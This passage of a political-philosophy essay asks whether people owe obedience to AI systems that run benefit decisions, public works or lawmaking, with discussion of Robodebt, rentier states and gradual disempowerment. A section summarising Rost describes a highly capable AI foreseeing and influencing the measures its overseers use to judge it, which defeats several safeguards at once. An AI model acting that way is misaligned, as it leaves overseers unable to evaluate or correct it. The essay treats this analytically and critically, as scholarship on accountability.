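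In one respect the agency has a stronger case with the Benefits Office than with flood protection, because a claimant has to apply. Her benefit is "readily available" rather than "open", so even Simmons could say that she has accepted it. Her silence would be poor evidence of consent, since she badly needs the money, but she has still sought it out and taken it. She therefore owes something to the people who pay for the scheme, such as filling in the forms honestly and returning any money paid to her by mistake.

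A claimant doesn't accept an AI system merely by accepting payments, and if it mistakenly orders her to repay 900 dollars, she has to pay more than her fair share. Every scheme makes some mistakes, and it could hardly work if claimants obeyed only the decisions they agreed with, so it might be fair to ask her to repay first and appeal afterwards. But if nobody hears appeals, she bears the whole cost of the mistake while everyone else benefits from the savings, which violates Klosko's condition that burdens be fairly distributed.

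Under the Charter, the good is law and order, which is about as presumptive as any good can be. People born after the handover have it because others obey the AI system's laws, so they may owe the same obedience in return, at least while the laws are fair. Fair play therefore gives the Charter's defenders a better argument for binding future generations than any form of consent does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Calvin Normore's complaint that the fair-play principle is "powerfully conservative", because people owe support to the scheme that exists even if they would have gained more from another. Defenders of the principle usually reply that people remain free to try to change the scheme, perhaps even by civil disobedience. The Charter's defenders can't give this reply, because the Charter leaves no way to change who makes the laws. They might say that permanence is part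 of the benefit, since a lawmaker whom nobody can remove keeps better order. But countries that can replace their lawmakers also have law and order, so the heirs could owe obedience to the laws in return for order without owing anyone a promise to keep the lawmaker.

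## Fair play when machines do the work

Under the fair-play principle, a free rider wrongs the people whose sacrifices she benefits from. Those people are easy to identify when volunteers pile up sandbags to keep her house dry, but harder to identify when an AI system runs the pumps. If nobody has given anything up, she may not be treating anyone unfairly.

### Who carries the burden

Hart's principle protects people who follow a scheme's rules, including taxpayers who fund an AI system. They give up money under a rule that applies to everyone, so someone who uses the system while evading the tax takes advantage of them.

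Users of an AI system usually owe no duty of fair play to the people whose writing or photographs trained it. A woman who posted gardening advice in 2012 did it for her own reasons, and she gave up nothing more when a company trained a model on it. She may have a complaint against the company for using her work without asking or paying, but not against everyone who uses the model. It is different when people contribute data under a shared rule. Suppose a health service asks all its patients for their medical records to train a system that reads scans. Most agree and lose some privacy. A patient who refuses but still wants the system to read her scans is free-riding on the others.

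The staff who oversee the system also make sacrifices, such as working at night, but they are paid for it. If the wages are fair, the burden falls on whoever pays them. Workers whom the system replaced may lose more than anyone, but they lost their income because of someone else's decision, not by following a rule. The people who obey the system's rules fit Hart's description best. A driver who stops at a red light restricts her freedom whether a police officer, a timer or an AI system controls the light.

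### Three schemes with 1,000 members

Suppose a town of 1,000 people keeps the sea out with a wall, and each resident spends 40 hours a year repairing it.

In one version of the future, AI-controlled machines take over most of the repairs. Each resident still does 2 hours of checks a year and pays 100 dollars in tax for the machines. The duty to work has shrunk by 95 per cent, from 40 hours to 2, but a resident who earns 25 dollars an hour needs four hours to earn the tax, so her total burden is 6 hours. Before the machines, skipping her 40 hours would have made each of the other 999 residents work about two and a half minutes longer. Skipping her 2 hours now would make them each work about seven seconds longer. That would still be unfair, because any of them would like the same exemption, but punishing her severely would be harder to justify.

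In another version, the wall has turbines that earn enough to pay for all the repairs, and nobody works or pays tax. No resident now benefits from another's sacrifice, so the fair-play duty to support the wall ends. Klosko's conditions don't restore the duty, because there are no burdens left to share, even though protection from the sea is a presumptive good.

However, the residents may have paid 3,000 dollars each to build the wall, and a newcomer benefits from that. It seems fair to ask her for a share, but once she has paid it, she owes nothing more. The residents might also be giving something up without noticing. If the turbines earn 100,000 dollars a year, the town could pay each person 100 dollars instead of spending the money on repairs. But the newcomer gives up 100 dollars too, so she can't free-ride.

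In the last version, the AI system sets the town's traffic rules and pays for itself. Each driver spends 5 hours a year waiting at junctions, but without rules each would lose 15 hours to traffic jams. A driver who ran every red light could save most of her 5 hours, but only because the other 999 drivers wait. So she still has a full duty to stop, even though nobody works on the system or pays for it. She owes that duty to the other drivers, so it doesn't matter that the machine has made no sacrifice.

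| Scheme | Work each resident owes | Money each resident owes | Obedience to its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall paid for by taxes | 2 hours instead of 40 | 100 dollars a year | Rules needed to keep the wall standing |
| Wall that earns its own keep | None | At most a share of the building cost | Not to damage the wall, which would be wrong anyway |
| Traffic rules | None | None | The same as when people set the rules |

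The duty to obey covers only restraint that benefits other people. If the traffic system ordered drivers to report every journey in advance and then never used the reports, those who complied would be making a sacrifice that benefited nobody, so a driver who ignored the order wouldn't be taking unfair advantage of them.

### Debts to the owner

A company might own the wall that covers its own upkeep. If the residents signed a contract with the company, they owe the agreed price. If the company built the wall without asking them, it is in much the same position as Nozick's book-throwers, though the residents might still owe it gratitude.

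The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Simmons, sets out conditions for such a debt. The benefactor must have made a special effort or sacrifice voluntarily, and not out of malice or self-interest. A company that protects the town because its turbines are profitable doesn't meet these conditions, though an owner who kept the wall running at a loss for her neighbours' sake might. But Simmons adds that benefactors have no special right to decide how they are repaid, so she couldn't demand obedience in return. If she threatened to switch off the machines unless the residents obeyed, they might have to give in out of need, but not because they owed it to her.

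The AI system does most of the work, but it makes sacrifices only if it has interests of its own that the work sets back. A system can try to do what the town wants without having any other goals. If some future system did have such interests, the residents might owe it fair treatment, such as not running it in ways that harmed it. They still wouldn't owe it authority over them, since doing your part in a scheme doesn't give you a right to make its rules.

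### Workers who pay for everyone else's savings

Suppose that, before it used AI, the town employed 50 of its residents to look after the wall, at $40,000 a year each. This cost $2 million a year, or $2,000 per resident. AI does the job for $500 per resident, saving everyone $1,500. The 50 workers find other jobs that pay $25,000, so each loses $15,000 in wages, saves $1,500 in tax and ends up $13,500 a year worse off.

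Klosko requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, but here 50 people bear a loss so that 950 can save money. The town could easily correct this by charging every resident an extra 750 dollars a year, which would replace the workers' lost wages in full and still leave all 1,000 people 750 dollars a year better off than before.

If the town doesn't compensate the workers it replaced with machines, its fair-play argument for taxing them to pay for those machines is weak, though it is as strong as ever for the other 950. One could object that nobody has a right to keep a job for ever, and that customers who stop buying from a baker don't have to compensate her. But those customers don't tell her that fairness requires her to support their new arrangement, as the town does with its former workers. The workers still mustn't damage the wall, because that would flood their neighbours.

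### When institutions stop needing people

Fair play is about what people owe a scheme that depends on their contributions. There is also a question of what a scheme will do for people once it no longer depends on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

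1. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. The systems also have to take account of what people want because they rely on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems affect one another. For example, a company that profits from automation can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
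5. So people could gradually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and might never get it back.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Charles Tilly's view that governments became more responsive largely because they needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

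The town with the sea wall shows how a change that frees people from a duty can also take away some of their power. Suppose 300 residents are angry with the council. When taxes pay for the machines, they can withhold 30,000 of the 100,000 dollars the council needs. When the wall covers its own costs, they have nothing to withhold. They would have more leverage under the traffic scheme, since 300 drivers ignoring the lights would block every junction. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make that kind of protest less effective too.

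Sharing the money from AI might not help. If the residents had lost their jobs and lived on payments from the council, they would depend on it more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who rely on the state to fix the economy must then hope that the state keeps serving their interests.

A possible reply is that democracies already look after people whose work they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, which suggests that a vote may be enough to protect people. But younger voters have parents and expect to retire themselves, and the government still needs their work. No democracy has yet been able to do without its voters' labour, so the example isn't decisive. The argument also depends on how far AI gets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual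 scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped when machines could do half of all jobs, governments would still need people for the other half.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from abroad, typically by selling oil, and only a few of its people help produce that income. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of how AI might make governments elsewhere need their citizens less.

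In the best-known test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross analysed data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD, and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Where exports of oil and other fuels were higher by about 14 per cent of national income (one standard deviation), the score five years later was about half a point lower. The estimated loss was 1.5 points for countries as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait.

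Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which employ more people and bring governments less money, did not. The effect was also larger in poor countries. Ross estimated that a country of 20 million people that began to export 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person was 800 dollars, but only 0.16 points if it was 8,000 dollars.

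Ross also looked for the reasons. One idea was that people who pay taxes demand a say in how the government spends the money. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the link with taxes disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He also found some evidence that oil-rich governments spent more on their armed forces, and that their people less often moved into the kinds of jobs that tend to go with democracy. He called his results on causes "suggestive, not conclusive".

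He added in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each country with its own past. This matters because countries differ in lasting ways that the data don't capture. If a government's misrule had driven out every industry except oil, the country would be both autocratic and reliant on oil, but oil would not have caused the autocracy.

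Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection to earlier research. They assembled data going back as far as 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They examined 53 countries that relied on such resources and concluded that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

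Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014). They argue that Haber and Menaldo are right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the period since. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and the money began to go to the state. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without it did so more than twice as often. The effect held even when they compared countries with their own past. They also object that nobody can tell whether oil held back the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had no oil. The oil producers had become somewhat more democratic, but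 the other countries' gains were much larger.

Ross was defending his own theory, but the timing does support it. If oil holds back democracy by letting governments live without their people's money, the effect should start when governments take control of the profits, and it apparently did. The timing is not proof, because democracy also spread through eastern Europe and Latin America in those years, and something else about those regions might explain part of the gap. Researchers have published hundreds of studies on this since 2001. Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a summary of Ross's later review of this research, reports that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer.

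This evidence suggests that income from AI could help autocrats avoid sharing power, but it gives much less reason to think that such income would turn an established democracy into an autocracy. Ross himself noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect of this kind in Norway, Britain or the United States.

In another way, oil may be too mild a comparison. A ruler with oil money still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, and they can refuse orders. Ross lists the United Arab Emirates among the states that have at times earned more than half of their revenue from oil. If the country's plan for agentic AI succeeds, its government might need fewer officials as well as less tax.

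It also matters who receives the profits from AI. If private companies keep them, as foreign oil companies once did, governments won't have the independence that oil gave oil-producing states after the 1970s. But if most people no longer earn wages, governments will have to get their money from the AI companies, and may listen to those companies more than to voters.

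## The natural duty of justice and the claim that AI decides better

Fair play gives a resident no duty to support a sea wall that pays for itself, because nobody is making a sacrifice for her. She might still have a duty to support the town's courts and benefits agency because they are just, or to follow their decisions because they decide better than she would. Neither reason depends on her consent. Rawls defended a duty based on the first, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on the second.

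### Institutions that apply to us

In sections 19 and 51 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says everyone has a natural duty to "comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". Natural duties apply to people regardless of what they have done or promised. Other examples are the duty not to injure people and the duty to help someone in danger when the risk is small. Rawls also says people must help set up just institutions where there are none, if the burden on them is small.

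Applied to the Benefits Office, the argument is:

1. Everyone has a duty to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to her.
2. The Benefits Office is just.
3. It exists, and it applies to this claimant.
4. So she has a duty to comply with its decisions.

If this works, it binds foreign residents, people who have never voted and people born after the office opened.

Simmons attacks the third premise. He imagines that some people set up a just, well-run institute to help philosophers, with rules requiring all philosophers to pay dues. It sends you useful material you never asked for, and then a bill. The institute's rules apply to you in the sense that they mention people like you, but it is hard to believe that you owe the money. The state's rules also mention you without your having asked. If "apply" means more than this, Simmons thinks, it must mean that you accepted the institution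 or its benefits, and then the duty is no longer natural.

Jeremy Waldron replied in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) that some principles of justice are limited in range. A scheme for sharing out a country's land and income weighs the claims of the people who live there, its insiders, against one another. Outsiders only have to avoid undermining it. Waldron follows Kant in holding that people who can't avoid living side by side will fight over resources unless they have common rules. Justice therefore requires neighbours to share a legal system, which sets that system apart from an institute for philosophers.

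This answers much of Simmons's objection, because it explains why a resident is an insider without assuming she chose to be one. It also explains why a more accurate benefits system in the next country has no authority over her, since her own country already has a body that decides benefit claims.

Simmons also objects to similar theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that under these theories, if one liberal democracy conquered another and gave everyone full citizenship, the conquered people would at once have a duty to obey it. He thinks this is absurd. An AI system that took over a working legislature by force and then treated everyone justly would be a similar case. Waldron's theory needs an account of how an institution may come to do the job, and the natural duty alone doesn't provide one.

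### How much a natural duty can cost

Even when an institution clearly applies to someone, a natural duty may be too weak to require her to obey it. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, points out that natural duties usually lapse when they become too burdensome. You must pull a drowning child out of a pool even if it ruins your best shoes, but you don't have to run into a burning building to save someone. Rawls puts this kind of limit on the duty to help set up just institutions but not on the duty to comply with existing ones, and Klosko objects that Rawls never explains the difference. If the duty to comply is also limited, it can't support heavy taxes or military service.

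The limit matters to the claimant whom the system has wrongly ordered to repay 900 dollars. If she lives on 12,000 dollars a year, the order costs her 7.5 per cent of her income, while someone who earns 90,000 would lose 1 per cent. Klosko guesses that the duty to help people in need might require 10 per cent of a person's income, or only 2 or 3 per cent. At the lower figure, the duty could require the richer person to pay first and appeal later, but not the claimant. Benefit systems mostly issue orders to poor people, so a duty that lapses when obedience is expensive is a weak basis for those orders.

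### Alice, Beth and Carolyn's car

The philosopher Christopher Wellman starts from the duty to rescue. Suppose Beth will die unless she gets to hospital, and the only way Alice can take her there is in Carolyn's car. Alice may take the car without asking. Wellman thinks a state may likewise coerce people who have not consented, if this is the only way to save everyone from the violence and disorder of life without a state and the burden on each person is reasonable.

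This explains why the state may use force, but not why any particular person must obey, since a state can survive a little tax evasion. Wellman therefore adds an argument from fairness. Rescuing everyone from disorder is a shared task, and each person must do her share of it by obeying the law. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), which he wrote with Simmons, he argues that someone who disobeys leaves her share of the rescue to others. Unlike Hart's fair play, this duty depends on what other people need, not on what the person who owes it has received.

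Rescue justifies only what the rescue requires. Alice may not take Carolyn's car if an ambulance is waiting outside, and she may not keep the car once Beth is in hospital. Likewise, an agency with enough caseworkers may have good reasons to prefer an AI system, but it can't say that claimants must accept the system because nothing else would save people from destitution. The Charter's defenders would have to show that the country needed rescuing and that only an AI lawmaker could do it. Even then, as under normative consent, the AI's power would last only as long as the emergency.

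### What would make an AI-run office just

Rawls's duty covers only just institutions, so the second premise matters as much as the third. Many writers who rely on natural duties think that good results aren't enough. Anna Stilz, whose theory draws on Kant, argues that the law binds people when it defines rights that apply equally to all, considers everyone's interests equally, and gives a voice to everyone it coerces.

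An AI system could be good at applying rights equally. Kant wanted a constitution "in which law itself rules and depends on no particular person". A system that applies one published rule to every claim may come closer to this than a hundred caseworkers whose strictness varies from day to day. Claimants have a voice if a legislature they elect writes the rule and can change it. So the Benefits Office could meet Stilz's conditions, at least if the legislature also approves the pass mark for borderline claims. The Charter can't, because it takes away the voice of everyone who comes later.

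The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli would ask for more. In *The Privatized State* (2020), which is mainly about private contractors, she argues roughly as follows:

1. However detailed a law is, whoever applies it has to make some decisions that the law leaves open.
2. These decisions settle people's rights, so they are legitimate only if someone makes them in the name of all citizens, rather than by imposing a private judgement.
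3. Acting in everyone's name requires public authorisation, and also a commitment to reason from a shared public point of view and to answer for the result.
4. Private contractors don't meet these conditions, even when they decide exactly as an official would have.

If she is right, an AI system probably doesn't meet them either. It can have a public mandate, but it isn't clear that it can take up a point of view on the public's behalf or answer for anything.

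Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, defend a similar but milder idea, a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable however capable AI becomes. Their argument concerns who answers for a decision, not how good the decision is. They also argue that a government can fail the public by refusing to use a system that would serve people better. One of them lists the Prime Minister's Office of the United Arab Emirates as an affiliation. On this view, a machine could decide a claim if an official had to defend the decision and could change it.

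Someone who cares only about results would say that even this is too much. If the system is accurate and a mistaken decision can be overturned on appeal, the claimant has everything she could reasonably want. This seems right for a parking fine but less so for a murder trial. Suppose a judge goes on holiday and leaves a system that always reaches the verdict she would have. The defendant gets the correct verdict, but nobody who could have let him go has listened to him. That loss seems to grow with what is at stake, which suggests that Cordelli is right about some decisions and wrong about many others. Disability claims fall in between, since they are routine for the agency but can decide whether a claimant keeps her home.

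### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Two scandals test these views, though neither involved a system as accurate as the one in the Benefits Office.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that the government pursued 433,000 people for 1.7 billion Australian dollars, or about 3,900 dollars each. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the law.

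The scheme also had an appeals process that could correct individual debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income for more than two years. It didn't challenge his rulings, which would have led to a public ruling. If one person in a hundred had appealed and all of them had won, the appeals would have corrected 4,330 debts and left about 429,000 standing. When one rule produces every mistake, correcting individual cases isn't enough, so the outcomes view needs appeals that can stop the rule.

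The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents, many of them in the 2010s, of claiming childcare benefit fraudulently or wrongly. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number at roughly 35,000 families and say that more than 2,000 children went into state care. A parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned a month later.

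Officials made most of the decisions in the Dutch case, which people often cite as a warning against letting machines decide. A self-learning model gave each application a risk score, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that it had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. Staff checked the applications that scored highest and applied a very harsh reading of the law. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove that she had paid the last 200 euros of her own share might have to repay all 10,000. When parents appealed, the highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. The first parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority, lawmakers and judges, and a second reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

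This is a problem for anyone who thinks a human decision is protection enough, because publicly authorised officials and judges dealt with these cases in the name of the Dutch state and the result was still unjust. Cordelli could reply that staff aren't exercising public judgement if they don't know why a file has reached their desk and must follow a rule that ignores the parent's circumstances. That seems fair, but it means her condition concerns how officials work, so a government can't meet it just by employing officials.

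Neither institution's demands were just, so Rawls's duty gave these parents and claimants no reason to pay. It is harder to see how they could have known this. A claimant in Australia could have checked her payslips, but few people can tell whether a whole system is just, and Rawls's duty requires them to obey only a just one.

### Raz and the better judge

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first party's orders than by trying to work out for herself what to do. This test doesn't depend on whether the whole system is just. He calls his theory the service conception, because an authority exists to serve the people under it. Its orders must reflect reasons that already apply to those people, and the orders replace those reasons instead of being added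 to them.

The replacement is the least obvious part, and an example shows why Raz needs it. Owen is a farmer who takes water from a river that other farms depend on, so he already has a reason not to pump when the river is too low. On his own, he correctly judges whether it is too low on 60 days out of 100, while an AI system does so on 90. Assume their mistakes are unrelated.

- On 58 days Owen and the system agree, and on 54 of these they are both right.
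- On 42 days they disagree. The system is right on 36 of these, and Owen on 6.

If Owen follows the system only when he agrees with it, he is right on 60 days, the same as if it didn't exist. If he always follows it, he is right on 90. He benefits from the system only if he follows it on days when he thinks it is wrong.

This gives a defender of AI rule a simple argument. Wherever AI judges people's reasons better than they do, they should obey it, and the better AI becomes, the more it should decide. The argument requires neither consent nor the sort of official that Cordelli describes.

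But this gives the system authority over only some people. Owen's neighbour is a hydrologist who is right on 95 days, so the system has no authority over her on this ground, though it might if the farmers had to pump in turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Raz accepts this consequence. He denies that people under any existing state have a general duty to obey its laws, since a law may have authority over some people and not others.

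In the Benefits Office, the system may apply the rules better than the claimant could but have less information about her life. If it lists her as earning 900 dollars in March, and her payslips show that she was in hospital, she will do better to trust the payslips. She may also be inclined to believe whatever saves her money, so Raz's theory doesn't imply that every claimant should trust herself. But it does imply that the system has the least authority over people who can show that it has made a mistake.

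Raz later added that authority covers only matters on which it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. Even if a system could choose your husband better than you could, you would have no duty to marry the man it chose. Choosing who makes its laws might be a similar matter for a people.

His theory doesn't support making the Charter's system permanent either. If the system makes better laws than people would for thirty years and worse ones afterwards, it loses its authority after thirty years, but people still have no way to remove it.

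### Being right and being the boss

Estlund thinks knowing better is not enough to give someone authority. In *Democratic Authority* he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, and you may be foolish to ignore her, but she can't order you to eat it. Similarly, Stone and Mittelstadt's investor would manage her friend's money well but has no right to do so.

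Raz has a partial answer, because he doesn't say that knowing more is enough. People must do better by treating the orders as binding, and deciding well must matter more than deciding for themselves. These conditions deny the doctor authority over your diet if your diet is your own business. They don't clearly exclude the AI system at the river, and Estlund's question still applies there. Owen would be unwise to ignore the system, and he would wrong his neighbours if he drained the river, but it doesn't follow that he would wrong the system, or the company that runs it, by disobeying. Raz has explained when it makes sense to obey, but if authority also includes someone's right to be obeyed, he needs something more. In Owen's case, a water agency that answers to the farmers could supply it.

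John Danaher, a legal philosopher, applied Estlund's worry to algorithms. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument that worries Estlund like this:

1. There are standards, independent of the procedure, by which to judge public decisions.
2. Some people know better than others what meets those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the power.
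4. So legitimate government is more likely if an elite of knowers rules.

Danaher's "algocracy" is a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions in ways that limit how people can take part in those decisions. A tax office is already partly an algocracy if software picks the people to audit and staff only send the letters. Danaher argues that anyone who favours rule by those who know best has the same reason to favour algorithms when algorithms produce better decisions.

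Danaher separates two complaints about these systems. The first is that they collect data secretly, which privacy law can address. The second, which he thinks is at least as serious, is that people may be unable to understand the reasons for a decision even when nothing is hidden. He favours a mixed view of legitimacy, on which both results and procedures count. Accurate verdicts wouldn't make a court that tortured witnesses legitimate, and a respectful procedure wouldn't be legitimate if it reliably led to disaster. On this view, an opaque system is better for being accurate but still defective because people can't understand its reasons. He is pessimistic because he thinks that giving up these systems would sacrifice too much and that people have no satisfactory way to keep up with them.

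Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity isn't wrong in itself, but makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of officials' duties to the public and of the public's rights. A judge who refuses to explain a sentence, for example, breaks a duty to the defendant. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply to it with less force, and that critics need a new explanation of what is wrong with algocracy.

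Volkov's objection to treating the system like a bad official is a good one, but it is weaker where an agency uses the system. The duty to explain a decision always belonged to the agency, not to the caseworker who wrote the letter, so an agency that replaces her with something it can't explain has broken its own duty. The objection is stronger against the Charter, under which no agency or minister is responsible for the laws. But the legislators who passed the Charter still owed the public a government that could explain itself.

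### When nobody can check the judge

Raz's theory also requires some way to tell whether an authority decides better. People needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. He thinks that judging the record could become impossible with a system far more capable than any human institution, even if it were trying to do its job. Its actions would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it.

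He also argues that safeguards which normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer questions from legislators, who can replace its governor. If three such checks each independently miss half of all serious mistakes, together they miss one in eight. But if all three require overseers to understand what the bank is doing, and the overseers can't, a mistake that gets past one check gets past all three, and together they miss half.

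Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. The open question is where real systems will cross that line. He considers the objection that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superhuman ruler, and replies that existing institutions get varied results. Central banks, for example, largely meet its standard for accountability. This shows that the test isn't biased against institutions in general, but not that a superhuman ruler had any chance of passing.

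Lack of understanding isn't always a problem, since anyone can see that a chess program wins without following everything it calculates. Rost himself suggests limiting systems people don't understand to areas where people can judge them by results. Benefit decisions may be one of these. If experienced caseworkers re-decide 400 randomly chosen claims and disagree with the system on 12, the agency can estimate its error rate at about 3 per cent without knowing how it works, provided the caseworkers are right. A tax code can't be checked this way, because people disagree about what a good one would achieve. So Raz's theory is least useful to the Charter's defenders, who need it most, and best supports AI authority in narrow jobs with checkable answers, as long as there are still people who can check them.

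### Joining the theories together

Each theory so far leaves some people or some decisions out. Klosko thinks philosophers give up too early when they reject the theories one at a time, since one may cover what another misses. His own version, limited to reasonably just liberal democracies, combines three principles:

- **Fair play** requires people to support goods that everyone needs, such as defence and public order.
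- **Mutual aid**, the natural duty to help people in need, covers benefits for the poor and disabled, as long as the cost to each person is fairly light.
- **The common good** covers useful extras, such as parks and museums. People must support these if the benefits outweigh the costs, the distribution is fair, and everyone has a fair say in the decision.

The principles can cover different services, strengthen one another where they overlap, or make up for one another's defects. For example, mutual aid can't explain why a British taxpayer should help people in Britain rather than poorer people abroad. Klosko answers that the taxpayer's fellow citizens, including the poor ones, help to provide the security he can't live without, so he owes them special concern. The institutions that "apply" to him are those that supply such essential goods. This is a better answer to Simmons's institute example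 than either mutual aid or Rawls's duty alone.

Simmons doubts that combining theories helps, and sceptics say that several unsatisfactory theories don't add up to a satisfactory one. Whether they do depends on why each one fails. If one theory covers only defence and another covers only help for the poor, together they cover both. But the sceptics are right when the theories all fail at the same point.

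Combining these arguments strengthens the case for the Benefits Office. Mutual aid explains why taxpayers must fund it, fair play explains why claimants must be honest with it, and Waldron's argument explains why this office, rather than a foreign one, decides their claims. If the legislature approved the AI system after a fair debate, the common good gives people who opposed the system a reason to tolerate it.

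Klosko treats the extras as a package, so a few unfair items don't end a person's obligation as long as the whole package is worth its cost. Suppose the state's services are worth 10,000 dollars a year to a claimant and cost her 6,000 in taxes and restrictions. An AI system without appeals makes her 500 dollars worse off, so she is still 3,500 dollars ahead. A government could use this reasoning to add almost any burden, one at a time. Simmons objects that a provider who adds something nobody asked for does so at his own risk. Klosko's conditions give some protection, since each programme must be in the public interest and the decision must be democratic. But that protection is weaker than it looks if the claimant must obey even when an individual programme fails the test. It would be safer to say that she still owes her taxes but has no duty to accept the lack of appeals.

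Waldron's argument, like fair play, may give later generations a reason to obey the ordinary laws made under the Charter, and Raz's theory may add a reason to follow the wise ones. Even combined, these theories give them no reason to keep the Charter's lawmaker. Of Klosko's principles, only the third covers what a community chooses beyond its basic needs, and it depends on everyone having a fair say. He also counts it as an advantage of democracy that people can reverse a bad decision.
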